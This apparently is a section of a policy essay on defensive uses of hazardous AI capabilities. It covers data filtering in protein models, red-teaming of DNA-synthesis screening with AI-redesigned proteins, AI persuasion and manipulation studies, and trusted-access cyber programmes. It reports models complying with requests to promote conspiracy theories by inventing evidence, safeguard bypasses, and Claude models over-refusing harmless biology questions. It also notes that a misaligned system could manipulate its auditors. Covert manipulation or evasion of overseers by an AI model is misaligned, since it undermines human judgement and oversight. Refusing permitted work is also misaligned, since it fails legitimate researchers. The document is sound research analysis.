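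## Biology: vaccines, surveillance and screening without hazardous knowledge

Defences against an epidemic mostly have to prevent infections or slow their spread, because people can't be restored from a backup as a hospital's damaged server can. Some of these defences depend on detailed knowledge of dangerous agents (viruses, bacteria and toxins that could kill many people), while others need almost none. The table lists them from least to most dependent on that knowledge.

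| Defence | What it needs to know about dangerous agents |
| --- | --- |
| Respirators, ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light | How airborne particles behave, and how microbes in general respond to treatment |
| Reading all the genetic material in sewage | Little to notice that an unfamiliar sequence is spreading, but much more to work out what it is |
| Screening orders for custom-made DNA | What known dangerous sequences look like, and perhaps soon what an unfamiliar sequence would do |
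| Designing vaccines and treatments | The shape of the agent's proteins, and which parts of them the body can attack |
| Forecasting variants | Which mutations would help the agent spread or escape immunity |

In the last two rows, attackers and defenders want to know many of the same things. If a model predicts that certain mutations would let a virus escape a vaccine, the manufacturer can start on an updated version, but the prediction would also interest someone trying to defeat the vaccine. Near the top of the table, an attacker would learn very little from the defender's work.

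Vaccine designers can get some of what they need during an outbreak, because laboratories can sequence a new virus from the first patients' samples. They still have to choose which part of the virus to put in the vaccine and how to keep it stable, and experience with related viruses helps a great deal. Several of the first COVID-19 vaccines, including those from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, used a protein that researchers had learned to stabilise by studying earlier coronaviruses. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers recently used a protein model to design more stable versions of a bird flu surface protein, then confirmed the result in the laboratory. A model without knowledge of viral proteins would probably be less useful for this.

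### Protection that works against any pathogen

A respirator traps small particles whatever they carry. Ventilation dilutes contaminated air, filters clean it, and ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes floating in it. Engineers can design and test all of this equipment with harmless microbes. An AI system trained without information about dangerous viruses could probably help these engineers almost as well as one trained with it.

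These measures also work against agents that nobody has foreseen, which would matter if an unaligned adversary designed a new one. But respirators protect only people who have and wear them, and few people will wear them without a warning. Cleaning the air does nothing about diseases that spread through food, water or insects, and none of this equipment helps people who are already ill.

The warning could come from metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage from a city or an airport. An ordinary laboratory test looks for one chosen pathogen, so somebody has to suspect that pathogen first. With sequencing, a computer can flag an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common week after week, without any information about what the sequence does. This also produces false alarms, because harmless microbes multiply too. Somebody then has to find out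 what the sequence belongs to and whether it can infect people, which takes knowledge of viruses.

### Protein models trained without viruses

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of what a biological model loses when data is withheld. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden ones, which teaches it which changes a protein is likely to tolerate. The researchers trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1%.

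They then had the models rank mutations by their likely effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using the Spearman correlation. In the largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins, but hardly changed it across 186 sets on non-viral proteins. The drop for viral proteins was 0.068 in the next largest model, which has 650 million parameters, and the smaller models showed no clear drop.

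The loss grew with size because the unfiltered models improved more on viral proteins as they got bigger. Their correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. If this pattern continues, filtering will reduce performance on viral proteins more in larger models. The researchers trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of the difference between sizes is chance.

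More than half of the total loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The correlation for that family fell by 0.342 over six sets of measurements, and it was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by just 0.018 over nine sets. The average loss over the 25 sets that didn't involve retroviruses was about 0.07. The filter would therefore make this model much less useful for studying HIV, but might make no noticeable difference to influenza forecasting.

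An influenza forecaster might not get much from the unfiltered model either. On one group of viral measurements, the model with the widest filter had a correlation of 0.141, and the published figures imply about 0.26 for the unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues note that this family of models is relatively weak on viruses. Data filtering could hurt better models more, but nobody can tell from this study whether it would.

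The researchers count filtering as successful to the extent that it makes a model worse on viral proteins and leaves it unchanged on others. But surveillance depends on the same kind of prediction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Chan and colleagues, scientists used protein language models to predict which variants would spread well or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The fall of 0.124 therefore measures what defenders lose as well as what attackers are denied, and the test can't show which matters more. Maiwald and colleagues caution that their scores do not measure anyone's ability to cause harm. The scores also don't show how much later a health agency would recognise a dangerous variant.

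Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, with a slight decline on non-viral proteins. The most expensive case was recovering the largest model's general performance on viral sequences, which took at most about $80 of computing. Recovering mutation prediction took roughly $16 to $23 at the same prices. These figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the data is public.

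Filtering is a weak safeguard against anyone with some skill in machine learning, because they can easily restore the lost capability. This also weakens the complaint that filtering harms defenders, since a public health laboratory with the same skill can repair its own copy of the model in about a day. Laboratories that don't do this are left with a weaker model. Even after the researchers trained the models further on laboratory measurements of mutations, the one with the widest filter still scored 0.063 lower than the unfiltered one on viral proteins. A health ministry with no machine-learning staff would probably have to use the filtered model as it came, and might not know what the model lacked.

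The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle to both defenders and attackers for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or the viral data. If that worked, approved defenders could restore what they needed without attackers being able to do the same.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3 leave out

Developers have already applied such filters to models that biologists use. The DNA model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of any viruses that infect eukaryotes, according to NVIDIA, which helped develop it. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi, so vets tracking a viral infection in cattle and scientists studying a crop virus lose help too.

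As intended, Evo 2 does poorly on the excluded viruses, and no better than chance on some tasks, according to ScienceBlog. The developers kept bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and this preserved at least one defensive use. Researchers used Evo models to design new bacteriophages, and 16 of the designs suppressed their target bacteria without suppressing unrelated strains. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't.

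When the company EvolutionaryScale trained the openly published version of its protein model ESM3, it left out sequences found only in viruses and sequences from the US government's list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. Maiwald and colleagues report that this made the model substantially worse at predicting mutation effects in viral proteins but little worse elsewhere.

These results show a loss of capability, but they don't show that any vaccine was delayed or any outbreak missed. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models of DNA and RNA on tasks closer to surveillance. The models had to identify which group a virus belongs to and what kind of host it infects, partly from short fragments of its genome. They did much worse on viruses from groups missing from their training examples, and on viruses discovered after those examples. Surveillance teams most need help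 with these unfamiliar viruses, and older methods, which compare a sequence with a database, also tend to fail on them.

The variety of the training data mattered more than model size. A small model that Ye and colleagues retrained on more varied data did 67.5% better than the original. This suggests that leaving out whole groups of viruses harms surveillance, but it isn't a direct test. Many of the 66 models lack viral data only because their developers had other uses in mind.

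Eight of the 66 models had broad viral training data, so a surveillance team that finds Evo 2 useless can choose one of those, but so can someone who wants to use a virus to cause harm. Chan and colleagues also describe a study in which retraining Evo 2 on viral data gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had never filtered the data. We therefore don't know how much defenders lost through the exclusion.

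### Testing DNA screening by trying to get past it

Most people would have to order DNA from a company to turn a biological design on a computer into something infectious, and many of these companies screen their orders. As *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, the usual method compares each ordered sequence with known sequences of concern and flags it if the closest match is one of them. Screening requires hazardous knowledge, but a list of dangerous sequences can contain that knowledge, much as antivirus software contains malware signatures.

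In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began to worry about a gap in this method, according to the company's *The Paraphrase Project*. Open-source AI tools can change much of a protein's sequence while preserving its shape and perhaps its function. A toxin redesigned this way might no longer resemble anything on the list.

Horvitz and his colleagues tested this by using such design tools against the screening software of four DNA synthesis companies. They published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025). They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the software did not catch them reliably, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The researchers and companies then wrote and installed patches.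 *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the patched software detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

The whole test took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. To investigate, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues made redesigned versions of harmless proteins in the laboratory (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). The result was fairly reassuring. According to Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, 2026), the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software while keeping it working. In their own follow-up, the patched or upgraded software largely held up against a harder version of the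 original test.

This is a good example of offensive skill helping defence. The researchers had to redesign hazardous proteins to find the weakness, and they needed the redesigned proteins again to test the patches. If they had used only tools that worked poorly on hazardous proteins, they might have concluded that the screening was fine. The tools were open-source, so an attacker could have found the same weakness. If no such tools had existed, the weakness would have mattered much less.

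In *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Khan and Thorat (2026) want such tests to become routine. They describe an earlier test in which the biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt's team, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised DNA from two dangerous agents. Most of the companies supplied it. The industry's association disputed that this was a failure, saying its system had worked as intended.

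Khan and Thorat also accept that a published test can teach attackers what to do. Researchers who tested a common sequence-matching program reported its false alarms but withheld the dangerous sequences it had missed. Wittmann and colleagues share the sensitive data from their follow-up only through an application process. A test that uses only harmless sequences may miss the failures that matter, but using hazardous ones can create legal and ethical problems.

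Screening may soon need more hazardous knowledge than a list of dangerous sequences provides. If design tools learn to make working proteins that resemble nothing in nature, comparing sequences won't identify the harmful ones. Wittmann and colleagues therefore want software that predicts what a sequence does, though none is ready for use. Such software would presumably have to be trained on many harmful proteins to detect what they have in common, and the developers of ESM3 removed these proteins from their public model's training data. A screening company could train a private model on the full data instead, but it would have to start from scratch or restore what the public model lacks.

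### The older dispute over defensive research

Governments argued about whether to study threats in order to defend against them long before AI could help. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may therefore keep a dangerous agent to test a vaccine. The treaty sets no specific limits on quantity and has no inspectors, so countries have to judge each other's purposes from outside.

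In September 2001, The New York Times disclosed three secret American projects that tested the limits of this allowance. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory, which it ran with harmless microbes, to find out whether terrorists could build one unnoticed. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported, to see whether the American vaccine would stop it.

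American officials said all three projects were defensive and legal. The vaccine test has the best justification. If an enemy may have a strain that defeats the vaccine, testing against a similar strain is the most direct way to find out whether the vaccine would fail, and soldiers' lives may depend on the answer. The bomb is harder to justify, because the treaty bans delivery devices designed for hostile use and makes no exception for protective purposes. Lawyers could argue that a model bomb built for testing had no hostile purpose, but a rival government would have found that hard to verify.

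Critics said that the United States would have treated the same projects in another country as signs of a weapons programme. If every government studies attacks in secret and assumes the worst about the others, each may end up with what it needs to build an arsenal. Defensive laboratories also hold material that an insider can steal. Weeks after the disclosure, somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender worked in the Army's biodefence laboratory, though the suspect died before the case reached court.

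A similar dispute followed in civilian science. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dispute is about experiments that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011, two groups led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details but changed its mind after the researchers revised their papers, and both papers were published in full in 2012. The American government paused funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for another suspension.

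Kawaoka argued that bird flu was already circulating in nature and might evolve the same abilities on its own. If scientists know which mutations let it spread between mammals, health agencies can watch for them, decide which strains to worry about and prepare vaccines against those strains. Observing natural outbreaks may not provide that knowledge until people are infecting each other. Agencies look for such mutations when they assess new strains, so the benefit is real, though it is hard to say how many infections it has prevented.

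Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and prominent critic, argued that even a small chance of an accident that could start a pandemic is too high. He and others also doubted the benefits, because a mutation can behave differently in another strain, and surveillance is often too sparse to find it in time. Researchers could learn many of the same things from safer work, such as studying single proteins or viruses that can't reproduce. The critics seem to have the stronger argument wherever a safer method would give nearly the same answer.

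A protein model is one of those safer methods. Running one can't release a pathogen from a laboratory, so the argument from accidents doesn't apply. Better predictions could replace some of the riskier experiments, and a developer who filters out viral data gives up that chance. The argument from misuse still applies, especially to an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it after release if it turns out to be dangerous.

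The value of finding a weakness also depends on how soon defenders can repair it. The DNA companies could install patches while the project was still under way. But if someone discovers how a virus could escape a vaccine, people stay vulnerable until they receive a new one, which usually takes at least months. An attacker who learns of the discovery could use that time. In this respect, the case for withholding is stronger for knowledge about making pathogens more dangerous than for software flaws, and DNA screening is closer to software.

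### How often models refuse harmless biology

Most biologists are more likely to encounter withholding when a chatbot refuses to answer a question. In *BioTIER* (2026), Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues at SecureBio measured how often this happens by putting 542 questions written by specialists to 52 language models, ten times each. They judged that a model should answer 144 of the questions for anyone and refuse the other 398 to the general public. They deliberately included some difficult harmless questions, with ten of the 24 topics close to dangerous ones.

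Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, refusing about 34 of the 144, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Several other Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. These models were also the best at refusing risky questions, with Sonnet 4.6 refusing 96.4% of them. The harmless questions Sonnet 4.6 refused were mostly on topics close to the dangerous ones, so a biologist asking about ordinary cell biology would seldom be refused.

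A developer may be able to refuse more risky questions without refusing more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5% in May, while its score on harmless questions changed by at most about two percentage points. The Claude models still refused far more of the risky questions, so this doesn't show that a developer can match their refusal rate without doing worse on harmless questions. The results also describe how the models, some of them several years old, behaved between April and July 2026. Three of the four models that the researchers retested had changed markedly on risky questions within weeks.

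The harmless questions leave out some of what a vaccine researcher would ask. Of the 398 risky questions, 149 concern dual-use research, including general laboratory techniques that virologists need for legitimate work. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models answer these for verified scientists but not for the public. They score a refusal as correct even when the person asking is a vaccine researcher with an ordinary account, so some of the help that defenders lose is counted as the safeguard's success, as it was with the protein models.

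*BioTIER* does not measure how much a refusal hinders a researcher and leaves that for later work. Many of the harmless questions close to dangerous topics ask for general or commonly known information that a biologist could find in a textbook, so refusing them probably hinders researchers little. It also does little to stop attackers, who can use the same textbook.

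## Persuasion: countering manipulation without practising it

Developers can leave viruses out of a biological model's training data because they know which sequences are viral. Persuasion has no such boundary between legitimate and harmful uses, since a doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics is persuading, and so is a fraudster who calls the same patient.

*Persuasion* means trying to change what people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. Honest argument does this without manipulation or deception. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses people's judgement, usually by hiding something they would want to know. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. A shopping assistant that recommends a book because the publisher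 paid for it, without saying so, is manipulating the customer, even if everything it says about the book is true. *Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief. A system that announces its aim but invents statistics is deceiving people.

### What developers restrict

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not even keep persuasion on the framework's second list, which covers research categories. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune, thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

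Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory. The company tests both whether a model succeeds in manipulating people and how readily it tries. The April 2026 edition of the framework lists manipulation as a misuse risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

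These policies are a poor guide to how the models behave. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21%, and usually argued against the theory instead. The only model that mostly declined therefore came from a company that had stopped tracking persuasion. Gemini's compliance doesn't breach Google's policy, because the threshold concerns how capable a model is. But the results suggest that developers are limiting their models' willingness to manipulate people rather than their ability to do it, and that they are doing so unevenly.

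### How persuasive AI is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed the policy by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Compared with an unpolitical chat, ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI by about 13.

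The debaters had chosen the policies, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. This brought them to 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

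AI's effect on participants' policy ratings fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they rated the policies again five to ten months later. AI also persuaded people to give about three times as much of a £1 bonus to charity as canvassers did, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a stranger. A system that somebody talks to every day might keep renewing its influence, but these experiments didn't test that.

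An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes models persuasive, using 19 models and 76,977 people. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than one point.

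The models' claims became less accurate as they made more of them. When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods probably didn't persuade people. When the researchers told another model to fabricate information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

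Attackers don't need a leading model for persuasion. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. If a developer made its best model worse at persuasion, attackers would still have most of this capability.

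### Warning people while it happens

One defence is a separate system that watches a conversation and tells the user when the other side is manipulating them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer people with tactics such as flattery, favouring particular brands and pretending to have human feelings.

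Without protection, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings.

The warnings that worked didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. Across the study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. People who saw the warnings may have become more cautious whenever one appeared. That is useful if the warnings are right, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a mistaken monitor can turn people away from accurate information.

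Labels that people see throughout a conversation may be less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some shoppers received an explicit warning that a chatbot would promote certain products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The study concludes that this kind of disclosure appears insufficient. Even after the researchers explained the manipulation, the vast majority of participants kept the book they had chosen.

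A developer could supply a monitor for manipulation without supplying a skilled manipulator, as with separate detectors for hazardous text. If the results on toxic text carry over, a monitor trained on few examples of manipulation would miss more of the disguised cases, but nobody seems to have tested this. The trial of *AI Watchdog* also doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an adversary trying to evade it. A system that persuades by supplying many relevant facts would look much like a helpful one, and its hidden aim wouldn't appear in the text.

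### Preparing people in advance

Inoculation, or prebunking, shows people weakened examples of manipulative tactics so that they resist the real thing later. In the game *Bad News*, for example, players pose as producers of misinformation, and afterwards they rate tweets that use common misinformation tricks as less reliable. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review this research, including a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation helps people tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything.

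The benefits of inoculation can be narrow. In five studies of emotional manipulation, inoculated people got better at identifying the tactic, but they got better at judging what was true only if the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from posts and other fixed material rather than conversations. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the chatbot, though the groups of about 30 people could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

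Writing the weakened examples used to inoculate people against manipulation takes a little manipulative skill. People can do this without AI when the tactics are familiar. It would be harder to inoculate people against a system that persuades with many plausible facts, because they would have to learn to be wary of something that is usually a sign of a good argument.

### Arguing people out of false beliefs

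In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI answer each believer's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in their two experiments, unusually large drops for this kind of correction, and the effect lasted at least two months. These results challenge the view, held by many psychologists, that facts could do little against conspiracy theories because believers hold them to meet psychological needs.

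Later studies extended the result. It held about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert (*AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, 955 participants). *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports reductions in belief in theories that are centuries old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied theories about events still in progress.

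*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which part of the conversation reduces belief by removing one part at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
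| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. Without facts, the AI turned to stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and these did little to change people's beliefs. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief lowered it by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated.

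So facts and reasoning accounted for most of the effect. Technique may still contribute, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the standard effect. It also removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so we can't tell from it which of these matters most.

A developer could therefore probably withhold a model's ability to flatter people or play on their feelings without making it much worse at debunking. Withholding knowledge could do more damage, since a model that knows little about viruses would presumably struggle to rebut a false theory about a virus's origin.

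### Whether debunking respects people's judgement

A system that argues people out of false beliefs changes what many people think, and they can't check most of what it tells them. In the standard conversations of *Just the Facts*, the AI made about 26 factual claims. If people give in because there are too many claims to examine, they end up with a true belief but haven't judged the matter for themselves.

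The conspiracy experiments give some support to this worry. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.1 points when told to argue against a theory the participant was unsure about, and raised it by 13.6 when told to argue for it. The two effects did not differ significantly. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative. People were responding to what looked like evidence, and a dishonest system could supply that too. A developer that isn't sure its system is aligned therefore has reason to be wary of using it for debunking. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

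*Just the Facts* provides evidence on the other side. Participants changed their minds when they got reasons but mostly didn't when they got only stories and sympathy, which suggests they were still using their judgement. Telling them the AI's purpose beforehand made no detectable difference. A defender can therefore state its aim openly and keep its answers short, probably without losing much persuasiveness. It is then no longer manipulating people by hiding its objective, though they still depend on its honesty.

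### Honest argument as a separate skill

If honest argument is a separate skill from manipulation, a developer can withhold manipulation without weakening the defence. The best evidence for this is an experiment in which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its debunking stayed about as strong as before, at 11.0 points, while its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was asked to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead.

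Lying seems to help mainly when the conclusion is false, so a defender who is trying to correct a false belief loses very little by being truthful. This makes persuasion unusual among the capabilities that developers withhold. The strategy-stealing assumption would otherwise suggest that a side that refuses to lie should be at a disadvantage against one that lies.

People also seem to be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe. The share of participants who would post publicly in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they talked to an AI that argued against it, but rose by less than nine points after they talked to an AI that argued for it, whichever of the four models they used. These were mock posts, so real behaviour may differ.

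The separation has limits. The same model did both jobs and only its instructions changed, so its honesty depended on willingness. Whoever controls the instructions can take that away. A model can also mislead with true statements, which is called *paltering*. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, AI promoting a theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points. A fact-checker would find little to correct in those conversations. The defender has to notice which facts were left out and why, which requires some understanding of how to mislead.

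### A person who is already convinced

Suppose a chatbot has convinced a nurse at the hospital, through conversations every evening for a month, that a vaccination campaign is a secret experiment. The hospital's assistant has to change her mind without lying to her or playing on her fears.

The conspiracy experiments are the nearest test. After GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the model promoted the theory. So honest correction can undo manipulation, at least when it comes immediately.

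The nurse's case is harder in almost every respect. The participants had started out unsure and had held their new belief for only minutes. They heard about the deception from the people running the study, whom they had little reason to doubt, and the second AI could respond to everything the first had written. The nurse might not show anyone her conversations. She might trust the chatbot more than the hospital, and the chatbot could answer each correction the same evening. None of these studies followed people whom an AI with a hidden aim had tried to influence for weeks, or had an honest AI and a manipulative one compete to persuade the same person. This is partly because researchers can't ethically leave participants with lasting harm.

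It is also unclear whether the assistant would do better by manipulating her back. The conversations without facts suggest that emotional appeals alone would achieve little, but those participants weren't attached to the system that had misled them. If she later found out that the assistant had manipulated her, that would also confirm what the chatbot had told her about the hospital.

The assistant may not have to persuade her itself. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might debunk about as well as AI if they had comparable evidence. A coworker she trusts could ask the assistant what the chatbot left out, check the answer, and then talk to her.

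## Giving offensive capability to defenders only

An analyst who wants an AI system to reverse-engineer malware may need the developer's approval first. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programmes for vetted users. If these programmes reach the defenders who need them in time, the fourth premise (that nothing else fills the gap) is false for cybersecurity.

### The programmes in December 2026

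OpenAI started its programme in February 2026. Members had fewer requests blocked, but they still could not create malware, steal data or test systems without authorisation, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April the company began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates in August. That month OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

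Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model, with looser safeguards on Mythos for vetted users. In early June, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber skills. The company released Fable 5 to the public that month, and the complaints and bypasses that followed suggest the problem remained.

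In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing, its defensive partner programme, with a second programme that had loosened the safeguards on its other models. The merged Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Two of the tiers in the table serve *red teams*, people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The terms for Anthropic come from Help Net Security and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and those for OpenAI from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*

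| Tier | Who may qualify | What it unlocks | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis, checking that flaws are real | Identity check, data retention |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Company check, login that resists phishing |
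| Anthropic Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Almost everything | Review together with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General models without the outside blocks on cyber requests | Identity check, monitoring, hardware security keys for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved teams doing advanced research or break-in tests | Models trained for cyber work, including GPT-6 Cyber for some customers | As for Blue, plus approved network addresses for high-risk tools |

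The lower access tiers unlock much less offensive capability than the higher ones. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on carrying out ten simulated multi-stage attacks, with five attempts at each. Without special access, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded.

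OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model at the time, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the outside classifiers but keeps the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, and those refusals accounted for nearly all the blocking of these requests. Neither company's test shows how often Blue or Defense members are blocked in ordinary defensive work.

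The number of defenders the programmes cover is unclear. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). Glasswing had about 50 partners in April and added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June (CyberScoop, *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*). The merged programme admits a much wider range of applicants, but press accounts of the merger give no total.

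Biology has similar vetting on a smaller scale. Liu mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the cyber one, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives that newer model's skill in biology research as one reason for limiting it to vetted organisations. Vetting is probably harder in biology, because a virologist has no way to prove that a question is for vaccine work that is equivalent to a hospital showing it owns the network it wants to test.

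### Matching users to content

The existing tiers sort people by the work they do. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting the model's answers as well. With experts' help, a developer would divide a sensitive subject into categories and decide what proof of identity or qualification each requires. The system would then classify each answer the model wrote and check whether the user had the right credentials.

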